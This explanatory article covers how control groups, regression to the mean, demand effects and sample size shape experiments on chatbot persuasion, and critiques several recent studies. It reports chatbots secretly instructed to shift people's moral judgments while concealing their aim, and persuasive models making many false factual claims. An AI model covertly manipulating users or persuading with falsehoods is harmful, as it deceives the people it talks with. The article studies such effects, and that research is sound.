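# How experiments separate targeted AI persuasion from the effects of ordinary chat

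## What each control group rules out

Researchers who study AI persuasion test whether talking with a chatbot changes what people think, want or feel. In the usual experiment, paid volunteers answer a question, talk with a chatbot such as ChatGPT for several minutes, and then answer the question again. For example, a woman might rate her support for a higher minimum wage at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, discuss the policy with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rate her support at 60.

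That ten-point change could have four causes. Someone may have instructed the chatbot to persuade her, and its arguments may have worked. The instructions may also have made no difference, because any informed partner would have given her facts she had not considered during ten minutes on the minimum wage. A friendly conversation with a machine about any subject might have made her more agreeable. Or she might have answered 60 without a conversation, since few people hold a view so exact that they give the same number twice in fifteen minutes.

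A rule against secretly instructing chatbots to persuade would help if the instructions were what changed a person's opinion, but would do nothing if an ordinary chat about wages changes opinions just as much. Asking people how persuasive they found the chatbot won't settle which is the case. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a spoken-conversation experiment on feminism in which participants in three groups found the chatbot about equally persuasive, although their opinions had shifted by different amounts and in different directions.

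### Random assignment and the treatment effect

Let Y(1) be the rating the woman gives after the conversation, and Y(0) the rating she would have given at the same moment if the conversation had not taken place. The effect of the conversation on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because she gives only one of the two ratings.

Experimenters get round this by comparing groups, called arms, to which they assign many people at random. Each arm then has roughly equal numbers of older people, trade unionists and people who click carelessly, and is also balanced on traits nobody thought to measure. The average answer in one arm can therefore be used to estimate what the other arm would have answered if it had received the same treatment. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of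 political scientists who run experiments, says randomisation is what allows researchers to interpret such differences. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment* explains that the simple difference in averages is also unbiased, meaning that the errors would cancel out over many repetitions of the experiment. In any single experiment, chance can still make one arm a little more educated than another, though this matters less as the arms grow.

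A before-and-after change in a single group doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. Suppose everyone in a study talks to the chatbot and average support rises by ten points. If a newspaper ran a sympathetic story about low-paid workers that morning, the ten points include the story's effect. They also include regression to the mean (people picked for extreme first answers tend to give milder second ones) and demand effects (participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly). Adding participants would make the estimate more precise but would not remove these influences. That requires a control group that experiences the same events and answers the same questions without the treatment, so that its average change can be subtracted.

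Researchers still ask the question beforehand because it makes their estimates more precise. People's first answers predict their second answers well. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, the two correlated at 0.94 among participants who didn't talk to a chatbot. Adjusting for the first answer removes most of the variation that existed before the conversation, which makes small effects easier to detect.

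### Four arms

The design that separates the four explanations has four arms. They differ as follows.

| Arm | Chatbot has instructions to persuade | Participant discusses the topic | Participant talks to an AI | Participant answers twice, same interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted persuasion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Generic on-topic chat | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Off-topic chat | no | no | yes | yes |
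| No-AI control | no | no | no | yes |

In the targeted persuasion arm, the chatbot is instructed to move people toward a set opinion, choice or feeling. These instructions are normally in the system prompt, which the operator gives the model before the conversation and the user does not see. A generic on-topic chat should use the same model for the same length of time on the same subject, without the instruction. The cleanest way to build such a pair is to change only the system prompt, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did with two chatbots, one more flattering than the other. In an off-topic chat, people talk to the chatbot about something else, such as pets or holidays. In the no-AI control, people do nothing, wait, or read something fixed.

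Control groups in real experiments don't always fit the table's categories neatly. A chatbot that isn't instructed to persuade may still favor one side because of its training. No-AI groups also differ in what participants do. Frantzi and colleagues asked theirs to record a short spoken statement of their views, so these participants had thought at least briefly about feminism. Subtracting their average therefore removes some of the effect of reflecting on the topic, which would remain if the control participants had simply sat and waited.

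Participants also don't always follow their instructions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial, gave some participants personal topics to discuss with ChatGPT each day and gave others non-personal ones. The researchers classified more than 40% of conversations in the personal arm as emotional support, a far higher share than elsewhere, so the assignment clearly had an effect. Still, an arm's name describes only the assignment, and a fair number of the conversations in it may be about something else.

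### The off-topic chat as a placebo

An off-topic chat works like a placebo in a drug trial. It reproduces the circumstances of the treatment (the screen, the typing, the attentive replies) but leaves out the targeted persuasion.

Gerber, Green and colleagues (2010), in *Baseline, Placebo, and Treatment*, used an experiment on whether prerecorded phone calls raise voter turnout to work out when a placebo group is worth having. Many people don't answer such calls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of households listen and that listening raises turnout by 4 percentage points. Turnout in the whole group assigned a call is then only 1 point higher than in an uncalled group. Dividing that 1 point by a quarter recovers the 4-point effect, but it also multiplies the random error by four. Researchers can avoid this by giving a second group a placebo call about an unrelated topic. People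 don't know what a call is about before they answer, so the same sort of people pick up for either call, and researchers can compare turnout among the listeners in each group.

Comparing treatment with placebo works only if the placebo doesn't affect turnout. Otherwise, the difference between the two groups doesn't equal the effect of the treatment. Gerber and colleagues therefore propose three groups: an untreated baseline, a placebo and the treatment. The baseline guards against a placebo that affects turnout, and the placebo guards against an unexpectedly low rate of contact. Their statistical method combines both comparisons into a more precise estimate than a two-group design would give.

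In chatbot studies, the equivalent of not picking up is leaving the study. People who dislike talking to machines may quit both chat arms as soon as the chat window opens, while similar people in a no-AI arm stay to the end. Comparing the two chat arms accounts for this, but not for people who quit midway because of what the chatbot wrote. If a pushy chatbot drives off those who disagree with it, the people who remain will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind. The remedy is to ask everyone the final question, including those who quit, and to count each person in their randomly assigned arm.

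Some topics require a placebo chat. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the control group chatted about travel because half of the twelve policy topics concerned chatbots, and using one for ten minutes could well change a person's view of how chatbots should behave. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the persuasive effect as the difference from a chat on a neutral, non-political subject.

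One of the two known weaknesses of a placebo chat is that participants may not expect it to change their views as much as a persuasive chat would. According to *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, active controls are better than no-contact controls, but researchers can credit the difference to the treatment only if the control group expects as much improvement as the treated group. Unlike a participant who has discussed beaches, one who has just heard six arguments for raising the minimum wage has a particular reason to think her answer about it should have moved.

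The other weakness is that the subject of the chat may itself affect people's answers. A chat about travel may cheer them up, or make them think of aeroplanes just before a question on climate policy. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that published survey experiments used placebos inconsistently. They recommend averaging over many placebos when the side effects of each one are unknown, and generated 5,000 placebo texts with GPT-2, an early language model, to do this. An AI persuasion study could do something similar by drawing each participant's off-topic subject at random from a long list.

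### Splitting the total

With all four arms in one experiment, the total effect breaks into three pieces. Write T, G, O and N for the average change in the targeted, generic, off-topic and no-AI arms. Then

T − N = (T − G) + (G − O) + (O − N).

The three differences always add up to the total effect, because G and O each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. In an invented example, average support for the minimum wage rises by 10 points in the targeted arm, 4 in the generic arm (G), 1.5 in the off-topic arm (O) and 1 in the no-AI arm. The total effect is 10 − 1 = 9 points. The instruction to persuade accounts for 6 of these (10 − 4), talking about wages rather than holidays for 2.5 (4 − 1.5), and talking to an AI at all for 0.5 (1.5 − 1). The 1-point rise in the no-AI arm is drift and noise, which the subtraction removes.

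The "effect of AI" in this dataset depends on the control group, so a reported number is incomplete without it. The effect is 9 compared with no AI, 8.5 compared with an off-topic chat, and 6 compared with a generic chat. All three results are correct. For a campaign deciding whether to offer a persuasive chatbot to voters who would otherwise not talk to one, the relevant figure is 9. For a regulator who expects people to keep asking chatbots about politics and wants to know what banning secret instructions to persuade would achieve, it is 6.

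A generic chat can move people in the opposite direction from a targeted one, in which case the instruction to persuade accounts for more than the total effect. Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, which measured views on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Relative to the no-AI control, a chatbot told to hold the "not far enough" position moved people by −0.96, one told to hold the "too far" position moved them by +0.38, and one with no assigned position moved them by −0.37. The "not far enough" chatbot therefore looks far more effective than the "too far" one when both are compared with the no-AI control. Compared with the chatbot with no assigned position, the shifts are 0.59 and 0.75, so the order reverses. The researchers did not test this second pair of differences, and they told the chatbots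 to maintain a stance, which is a weaker instruction than telling them to persuade.

Attributing each difference between neighbouring arms to one ingredient also assumes that the arms differ only in that ingredient. If the persuasive chatbot writes replies three times as long as the generic one's, the 6 points include any effect of length. An instruction to persuade also usually replaces something else the chatbot would have done. If the generic chatbot spent its ten minutes laying out both sides, T − G measures the effect of replacing a balanced discussion with a one-sided one, which is slightly different from the effect of adding persuasion.

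The small effects are also hard to measure. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) of 25 points, and each arm has 500 people. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two arms is then about 3 points either way, which is smaller than the 9-point and 6-point effects but larger than the 2.5-point one. If first and second answers correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the first reduces the margin to about 1.4 points, enough to distinguish the 2.5-point effect from zero. Even with that adjustment, a study would need about 7,500 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the half-point effect of talking to an AI at all. So when an experiment of ordinary size finds no significant difference between off-topic chat and no AI, the true difference may be zero or just small.

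### Two meanings of "targeted"

"Targeted" can mean that a message aims at an outcome, as when a chatbot is meant to persuade people to support a higher minimum wage, whoever they are. It can also mean that a message is fitted to a person, as when the chatbot knows that a user runs a café and talks about staff turnover. The four arms deal only with the first sense. Here "targeted" always has that meaning, and "tailored" is used for the second.

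If the chatbot in the targeted arm had also received each participant's age, job and party, the 6-point difference from the generic chat would combine the effects of trying to persuade and of tailoring the message to the person. To separate them, the experiment would need a fifth arm, in which the chatbot has the same instruction to persuade but no information about the participant. If participants in that arm moved by 9 points (again an invented number), 5 of the 6 points would come from trying to persuade and 1 from tailoring. Without that arm, a company selling personal profiles could attribute all 6 points to tailoring.

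Control groups are also useful outside persuasion research. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a summary of the user's earlier conversations or of an intake survey; the control chatbot had neither. Several changes over the week, such as in how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without the control chatbot, researchers could have wrongly concluded that personalisation brought people closer to the AI.

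Any chatbot in a conversation tailors its replies to some degree, because it answers the objection the person has just typed. Taking away the person's profile doesn't remove this tailoring. To remove it, researchers give every reader the same fixed text, called a static message, but this also removes the back-and-forth of conversation.

### Opinions, goals and moods

The calculation is the same for every outcome, but some outcomes are easier to observe directly than others. An opinion is a judgment about what is true or what ought to happen, and researchers usually measure it by asking how much people agree with a statement. Hackenburg and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, and Hewitt and colleagues used one from 0 to 10. Frantzi and colleagues relied on a single question and added two decoy questions, on social media and climate change, to keep people from anchoring on their first answer.

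A goal is what a person means to do. Researchers can ask about intentions or observe choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured the share of participants who picked a sponsored product, and in one study Hackenburg and colleagues counted real money given to a charity. A mood is how someone feels at the moment. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate feelings such as cheerfulness or anxiety before and after the chat. Mood can change within minutes for reasons unrelated to the study, so it is especially important to have a control group measured over the same period.

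Reviews often put different outcomes on one scale by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so a ten-point effect becomes 0.4 if the standard deviation is 25. This gives the effects a common unit but doesn't make the outcomes equivalent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies whose outcomes included attitude change, intentions, compliance and how effective people judged a message to be, and it warns that some of these may be closer to actual behaviour than others. For example, someone can rate a message as effective without acting on it.

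## Change that occurs without persuasion

In the invented minimum-wage experiment, average support rose by a point in the arm where nobody talked to a chatbot. Real control groups also change, because opinions drift, the first question affects the second answer, extreme answers become milder, and some participants try to be helpful. A control arm automatically accounts for some of these effects but not all, and regression to the mean can bias the results even when the control arm looks adequate.

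### Natural drift

Natural drift is partly real change, such as when a news story shifts opinions in every arm, and partly noise in the answers. Someone with a vague view might choose 50 on Monday and 57 on Tuesday without reconsidering anything. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, describe an earlier experiment with 965 students, in which many of those whose answers changed said their opinions had not. Jordan and colleagues treat these reports as inaccurate. Some people surely do forget their earlier answers, but a person can also keep the same opinion and give it a different number.

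Noise moves some answers up and others down, so it mostly cancels out in the average of a large group, while news usually moves answers in one direction and doesn't cancel. Subtracting the control arm's change accounts for both, as long as researchers also recontact the control arm in any follow-up. If they recontact only the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot, they can't know how much everyone else's answers changed in the meantime.

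### Being asked twice

Asking people for their opinion before the conversation may affect the results. The question might start them thinking about the issue, make them want to answer consistently later, or reveal what the study is about. For these reasons, many political scientists have asked for opinions only once, at the end.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies to test whether asking participants the same question before and after treatment changes the treatment effect. Asking twice tended to give the same effects as asking once, with much greater precision. They encouraged researchers to ask twice, and many did.

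Jordan and colleagues then repeated the test with 13,163 American adults in three separate samples. Three of their six experiments used the same before-and-after format as chatbot studies, giving nine comparisons across the three samples between asking once and asking twice. In all nine, the treatment effect was smaller among people who had answered beforehand. The reductions ranged from 10% to 56%, although only three were statistically significant on their own. For example, one experiment told people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the sample from Prolific, a paid-survey website, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who answered once and by 6.8 points among those who answered twice.

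Asking for people's opinions before the treatment seems to make them less responsive to it. Subtracting the control arm doesn't correct this, because subtraction removes only changes that both arms share, and the control arm has no treatment to respond to. Researchers can correct for it by skipping the first question for a random part of the sample and comparing the results. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because a precise estimate that is slightly too low is usually closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a wide margin of error. Their treatments were a sentence or a short paragraph, so the reduction after a ten-minute conversation could be larger or smaller. If the first question also makes people less responsive to a conversation, before-and-after chatbot studies somewhat understate persuasion.

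### Regression to the mean

An answer can be treated as a settled opinion plus a passing error, which depends on the person's mood or on what came to mind. If answers on a scale from 1 to 9 average 5.4, the people who answered 8 include some whose settled opinion is 8, some at 7 who erred upward, and some at 9 who erred downward. Since 7 is closer to the average, more people are at 7 than at 9, so the group's settled opinions average less than 8. When the group answers again, the errors are new, and the average answer is also below 8.

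If the two sets of answers have the same mean and the same spread, the expected result is

expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean),

where r is the correlation between the two measurements. When r is 1, people repeat themselves exactly and there is no regression. When r is 0, the first answer says nothing about the second, and every group goes all the way back to the mean. With a first score of 8, a mean of 5.4 and r = 0.7, the expected second score is 5.4 + 0.7 × 2.6 = 7.22. The group falls by 0.78 points with no persuasion at all. By the same formula, people who first answered 3 rise to 3.72.

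Across a whole sample the falls and rises balance, so the overall average stays at 5.4. These shifts don't bias an experiment that randomly assigns everyone to the same few treatments, because each arm contains the same mixture of high and low starters. They can bias the results when researchers recruit people for their extreme first answers or treat people differently depending on those answers. Researchers then need a control group with the same first answers, not just the same overall average.

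### A chatbot that pushed toward the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows this problem unusually clearly. Fifty-three young adults at the University of Hong Kong each rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, on a scale from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

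In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the initial rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating considerations, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or how easily the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it brought up foreseeable harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, which served as the control, a chatbot running on the same language model discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The order of the rounds was random, and 47 participants rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

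The chatbot was instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Regression to the mean also moves ratings in these directions, so a chatbot with no influence would have appeared to succeed at both.

The average ratings are below. Every participant in the follow-up had at least one act that the chatbot tried to excuse, but only 26 had one that it tried to condemn, so the control averages for those 26 appear separately.

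| Acts | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Off-topic chat (same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Off-topic chat (same 26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues found no significant change in the control ratings and concluded that moral judgments are generally stable. But the control average combines high and low ratings and starts near the middle of the scale, so it would hardly move even if regression to the mean lowered the high ratings and raised the low ones by a full point each.

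Teng and colleagues' summary measure has a related flaw. It expresses each change as a fraction of the first rating, but it assigns the sign differently for the two kinds of chat. For the persuasive chats, a change counts as positive whenever it goes the chatbot's way. For the off-topic control chats, rises count as positive and falls as negative. If one act starts at 8 and another at 3, and both regress as in the example above, they end at 7.22 and 3.72. The average change is then +0.17 when scored as persuasive chats and +0.07 when scored as control chats. This difference of 0.10 arises without any persuasion, and it is close to the differences that Teng and colleagues report, which are 0.11 straight after the chats and 0.13 two weeks later. The correlation of 0.7 is only an assumption, so the example doesn't show that regression produced their result, but it does show that their measure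 can't distinguish regression from persuasion.

In a much better supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues split the control acts by whether the first rating was above or below 5, and compared each group with the persuaded acts that had started on the same side. Straight after the chats, the persuaded ratings had moved in both directions and the matched controls had not. The difference was clear for acts that started low (p = 0.008) and borderline for acts that started high (p = 0.045). It makes sense that the control ratings didn't move, because people remember what they answered five minutes ago and have little chance to regress. So the conversations probably did change ratings in the short run. But the experiment had no generic chat on the same topic, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's one-sidedness from the effect of spending five minutes discussing the manager and his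 relative instead of cats.

### The two-week follow-up

Teng and colleagues also claim that the effects lasted for two weeks and grew stronger, but their own tests found no significant difference between the ratings straight after the chat and those two weeks later. For persuaded acts, the change from the first rating did increase over that time, from 0.74 to 1.04 standard deviations for leniency and from 1.58 to 2.27 for strictness. These figures do not subtract any change in the control.

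The leniency effect, which rests on the larger group, did not grow once the control group's change was subtracted. Immediately after the chat, ratings had fallen by 0.50 points in the persuaded group and 0.03 in the control group, a treatment effect of 0.47. Two weeks later, they had fallen by 0.67 and 0.20, so the effect was still 0.47. The strictness effect grew from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but regression to the mean would raise low ratings over two weeks, and the control average doesn't account for that.

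Splitting the control ratings by starting point accounts for regression to the mean. Between the end of the chats and the follow-up, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while ratings in the persuasion condition that had also started above 5 stayed about the same. The two changes differed significantly (p = 0.033). Teng and colleagues read this as evidence that persuasion lasted independently of regression, since only the controls regressed.

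But the persuaded ratings had also started high, so they should have regressed too. If the chatbot had permanently lowered them by half a point, they would have fallen along with the controls over the two weeks and stayed half a point below where they would otherwise have been. Instead, they held steady while the control ratings fell toward them. With invented numbers, if persuaded ratings dropped 0.5 and stayed there, while matched controls dropped nothing at first and 0.3 by the follow-up, the treatment effect shrank from 0.5 to 0.2. One explanation is that the chatbot got people to reconsider a hasty, extreme rating that they would have softened anyway the next time they saw it.

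The supplement doesn't give average ratings for the split controls, so readers can't calculate from it how much of the effect remained. It also doesn't test the change from first rating to follow-up against matched controls, which would settle the question. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much regression alone could change the ratings. With a mean of about 5.4, a correlation of about 0.68 between ratings two weeks apart would take the leniency ratings from 7.48 to 6.81 without any chatbot. That correlation is believable for single judgments about odd short stories. To take the strictness ratings from 3.19 to 4.67, the correlation would have to be as low as 0.33, so regression is less likely to explain all of that change. However, the matched comparison for low ratings included only about 20 people. The controls' ratings rose, as regression predicts, but the test was inconclusive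 (p = 0.120).

One defense of a lasting effect is that all the participants had both kinds of chat, so the persuasion may have spread. Someone who has heard several arguments for leniency might later judge acts she never discussed more leniently. The fall in high control ratings would then reflect persuasion that spread to the control chats, and the narrowing gap would hide it. Statisticians call this carryover. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) works out the consequences for the simplest case, where everyone gets two treatments in random order. The combined estimate equals the true effect plus half the difference in average carryover between the two orders, so the estimate is right if both orders produce the same carryover.

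Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and proceed if the result is not significant. Liu and Zhang show that this is unreliable, because the test usually has less power than the test for the treatment effect itself. They took real data on a three-point scale and subtracted 0.2 points from the second answers in one of the two orders, and the test still did not detect carryover. They recommend arguing from the subject matter that carryover should be equal in both orders, and reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. A simpler remedy for Teng and colleagues' question is to add a separate group of people who have only off-topic chats, since persuasion could not carry over into their ratings.

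### Demand effects

A participant who has just heard five minutes of excuses for a manager may suspect that the researcher expects a milder rating, and give one. To reduce this risk, Teng and colleagues had participants speak to the chatbot in Chinese, and the experimenter, who didn't understand Chinese, told them so. The researchers also instructed the chatbot never to reveal which way it was trying to influence participants. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive and off-topic chatbots as equally likable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because a person can find two conversations equally pleasant and still notice that only one of them was arguing for something.

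Ratings of how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment are weak evidence against a pure demand effect. Someone who wanted to appear persuaded would probably have changed these ratings too, but they moved only slightly after the chats, and by the follow-up their summary measure no longer differed from the control.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to help researchers confirm a hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and told a random part of the sample what the researchers expected to find. The treatment effects were no larger among those who were told. The researchers then offered some participants 25 cents for answering in line with the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus added 14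 percentage points to the treatment effect in a study about going to war with a democracy and about 5 in a study about welfare. The bonus had no detectable effect in the samples from a commercial survey company.

Participants might also guess the hypothesis without being told, so Mummolo and Peterson looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. Treatment effects in this group were 6 points larger, a difference that could easily be chance. If it were entirely due to demand, it would inflate an average treatment effect by 2 to 3 points, from about 18 to 21. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) used a similar method on 11 standard economics tasks, telling participants what the researchers hoped for. Its bounds on the demand effect average 0.13 standard deviations.

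These results are reassuring for large effects but less so for small ones, since 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, which is more than some of the differences between neighbouring arms in a chatbot study. The results also may not apply to chatbots at all. A blog post titled *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that Mummolo and Peterson found no demand effects because their participants weren't attending closely. Mummolo and Peterson partly agree, since many participants couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. But nobody can talk to a chatbot for ten minutes without noticing the subject, and if the chatbot keeps producing arguments for a higher minimum wage, its purpose isn't hard to guess.

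The most direct way to check for demand effects, where participants give the answers they think researchers want, is to tell a random part of each chat arm what the researchers hope to find. If the treatment effect doesn't change, demand effects are unlikely to explain it. Researchers can also place the key question among decoy questions, or present a later follow-up as an unrelated survey.

### How many participants a comparison needs

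Asking beforehand has a cost in slightly smaller effects, and the benefit is in sample size. Suppose a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level. The number of participants it needs in each arm is roughly

n = 15.7 × SD² × (1 − r²) / effect².

The standard error of a difference between two averages is SD × √(2/n). To reach 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are for clearing the significance threshold and 0.84 for clearing it four times out of five. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, times SD² over effect². Adjusting for the first answer leaves only a fraction 1 − r² of the variance, so the sample can shrink by the same fraction. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the formula gives these numbers per arm:

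| True effect | No first question | r = 0.8 | r = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | 35 | 11 |
| 5 points | 390 | 140 | 46 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 | 290 |

The last column uses the correlation from Frantzi and colleagues' experiment. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the saving assumes the extra question doesn't drive participants away. But at r = 0.8, a study would have to lose nearly two thirds of its participants before that question stopped improving precision.

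The required sample size depends on the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. Controls that more closely resemble the treatment therefore need larger samples. Suppose a persuasive chatbot moves people 10 points more than no conversation would, but only 2 points more than an ordinary chat about the same topic. Detecting the first difference takes 35 people per arm, and detecting the second takes 880. A study with 35 per arm would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the 2-point difference. Any significant difference it did find would be at least 7 points, more than three times the true effect. A big difference between a persuasive and a generic chatbot in a small study may therefore be due to chance.

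Teng and colleagues planned their sample to detect large effects and calculated that the main analysis needed at least 21 participants. The study was large enough to show that ratings changed after a persuasive chat, but it was very small for testing whether the change lasted, which depends on small differences between matched groups.

### One person's change

A reliable treatment effect describes a group. A 2-point average effect could mean that everybody moved by 2 points, or that one person in twenty moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot changed her own mind has only one pair of answers to compare, from before and after the chat, so random variation in them can't average out as it does across a group.

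In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed a way of judging such a pair, for therapists who wanted to know whether a particular patient had improved. Their reliable change index divides the person's change by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce:

index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − r))).

Here r is the reliability of the measure, for instance its test-retest correlation over an interval too short for real change. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, error alone would produce a change that large less than 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 25, a person has to move by 31 points if r = 0.8 and by 17 if r = 0.94. The woman who went from 50 to 60 on the minimum wage moved too little to meet either threshold, even if the average shift in her arm is not in doubt. On Teng and colleagues' scale, where ratings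 of a single act in a pilot study had a standard deviation of around 2.5, a reliability of 0.7 would require a change of nearly 4 points out of a possible 8.

The index does not identify what caused the change or correct for regression to the mean. If r is 0.8, someone who first scores 90 in a population that averages 50 would be expected to score 82 the second time, and the index would count those 8 points toward persuasion. Passing the threshold is also weak evidence about any one participant in a large study. Among 1,000 people in a control arm whose opinions never changed, about 50 would pass it by chance, some 25 in each direction. Researchers who report how many people a chatbot "reliably" moved therefore have to subtract the number who moved as far in the control arm, just as they do with averages.

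## Experiments that compare chatbots with no AI

A no-AI control group may do nothing, read a persuasive message, or read arguments that lean the same way as the chatbot's. The more persuasive the control group's reading, the smaller the chatbot's effect looks, even if the chatbot conversations are the same.

### No persuasive material

Before the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on British adults from Prolific for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The three experiments had 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of individuals at 42,357.

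Each participant was randomly assigned one of 707 political positions on subjects such as housing, immigration and public-sector pay. They rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. People in the treatment group then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a set position. They had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, although participants earned nothing extra for staying. Everyone then rated their agreement again.

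In the main text, Hackenburg and colleagues define the control only as a group that had no persuasive conversation. Those participants could have gone straight to the second rating or chatted about something neutral. If they had no chat, the treatment effect combines the instruction to persuade, about ten minutes on the topic, and any effect of talking to an AI at all. A neutral chat would remove the last of these. Either way, the control participants had already written about the issue, so comparing the groups also removes some of the effect of reflecting on it.

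Averaged over all conditions, the chatbots moved people 9.4 percentage points further than the control. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest effect, at 11.76 points, followed by GPT-4.5 at 10.51, Grok 3 at 9.05 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 8.62.

Everyone who talked to any of these models was talking to an AI about politics, so comparing the models separates the effect of what they wrote from the effect of simply chatting with an AI. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. In a direct comparison across all of that experiment's conditions, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and that difference must come from what it wrote. Size also mattered, but less. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with 1.59 more points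 of persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbots' instructions. Chatbots given the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and those instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens to them, did worse than the basic instruction. If people changed their minds mainly because someone was paying attention to them, deep canvassing should have done well. This suggests that much of the persuasion came from the arguments, but it isn't decisive because, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, people may find a chatbot's listening less sincere than a human's.

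The persuasion seems to have come specifically from the number of factual claims. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Many of the claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the falsehoods don't appear to have been what persuaded people. In one arm, the researchers told a model to make information up, and its persuasiveness did not rise (−0.73 points, p = 0.157).

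To see how persuasive a determined persuader could be, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training, the instructions and any personal data. The average effect of these conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the position. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

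People who quit because of what a chatbot writes can bias a comparison like this. Only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants left after assignment, somewhat unevenly across the arms, and the main results held when the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

### A static message

A control group that reads nothing persuasive can't show whether a chatbot is needed, because a leaflet might have had the same effect. In two of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation.

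| Model | Static message against control | Conversation against static message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 2.94 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points |

For both models, reading the message produced about two thirds of the effect of the conversation. The rest is the advantage of conversation, which is statistically significant (p < 0.001 for both). Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as a gain of 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The 41% doesn't match their other figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

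Conversation differs from a short message in several ways at once. The chatbot answers the objection a person has just raised, which a fixed text can't do. It has nine minutes to persuade, whereas most people can read 200 words in about one minute. It can present more facts, and participants have to type replies, which may make them think harder.

By a rough estimate, extra facts can't fully explain a 3-point advantage over static messages. Conversations across the three experiments averaged 5.6 checkable claims. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain at most about 1.7 points, and less if the static messages also contained facts. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may well have made more claims than the average model, and the 0.30 figure comes from comparing different instructions, which changed more than the number of claims. A better test would show some participants the transcript of another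 person's conversation, so that they got the same facts at the same length but no answers to their own objections.

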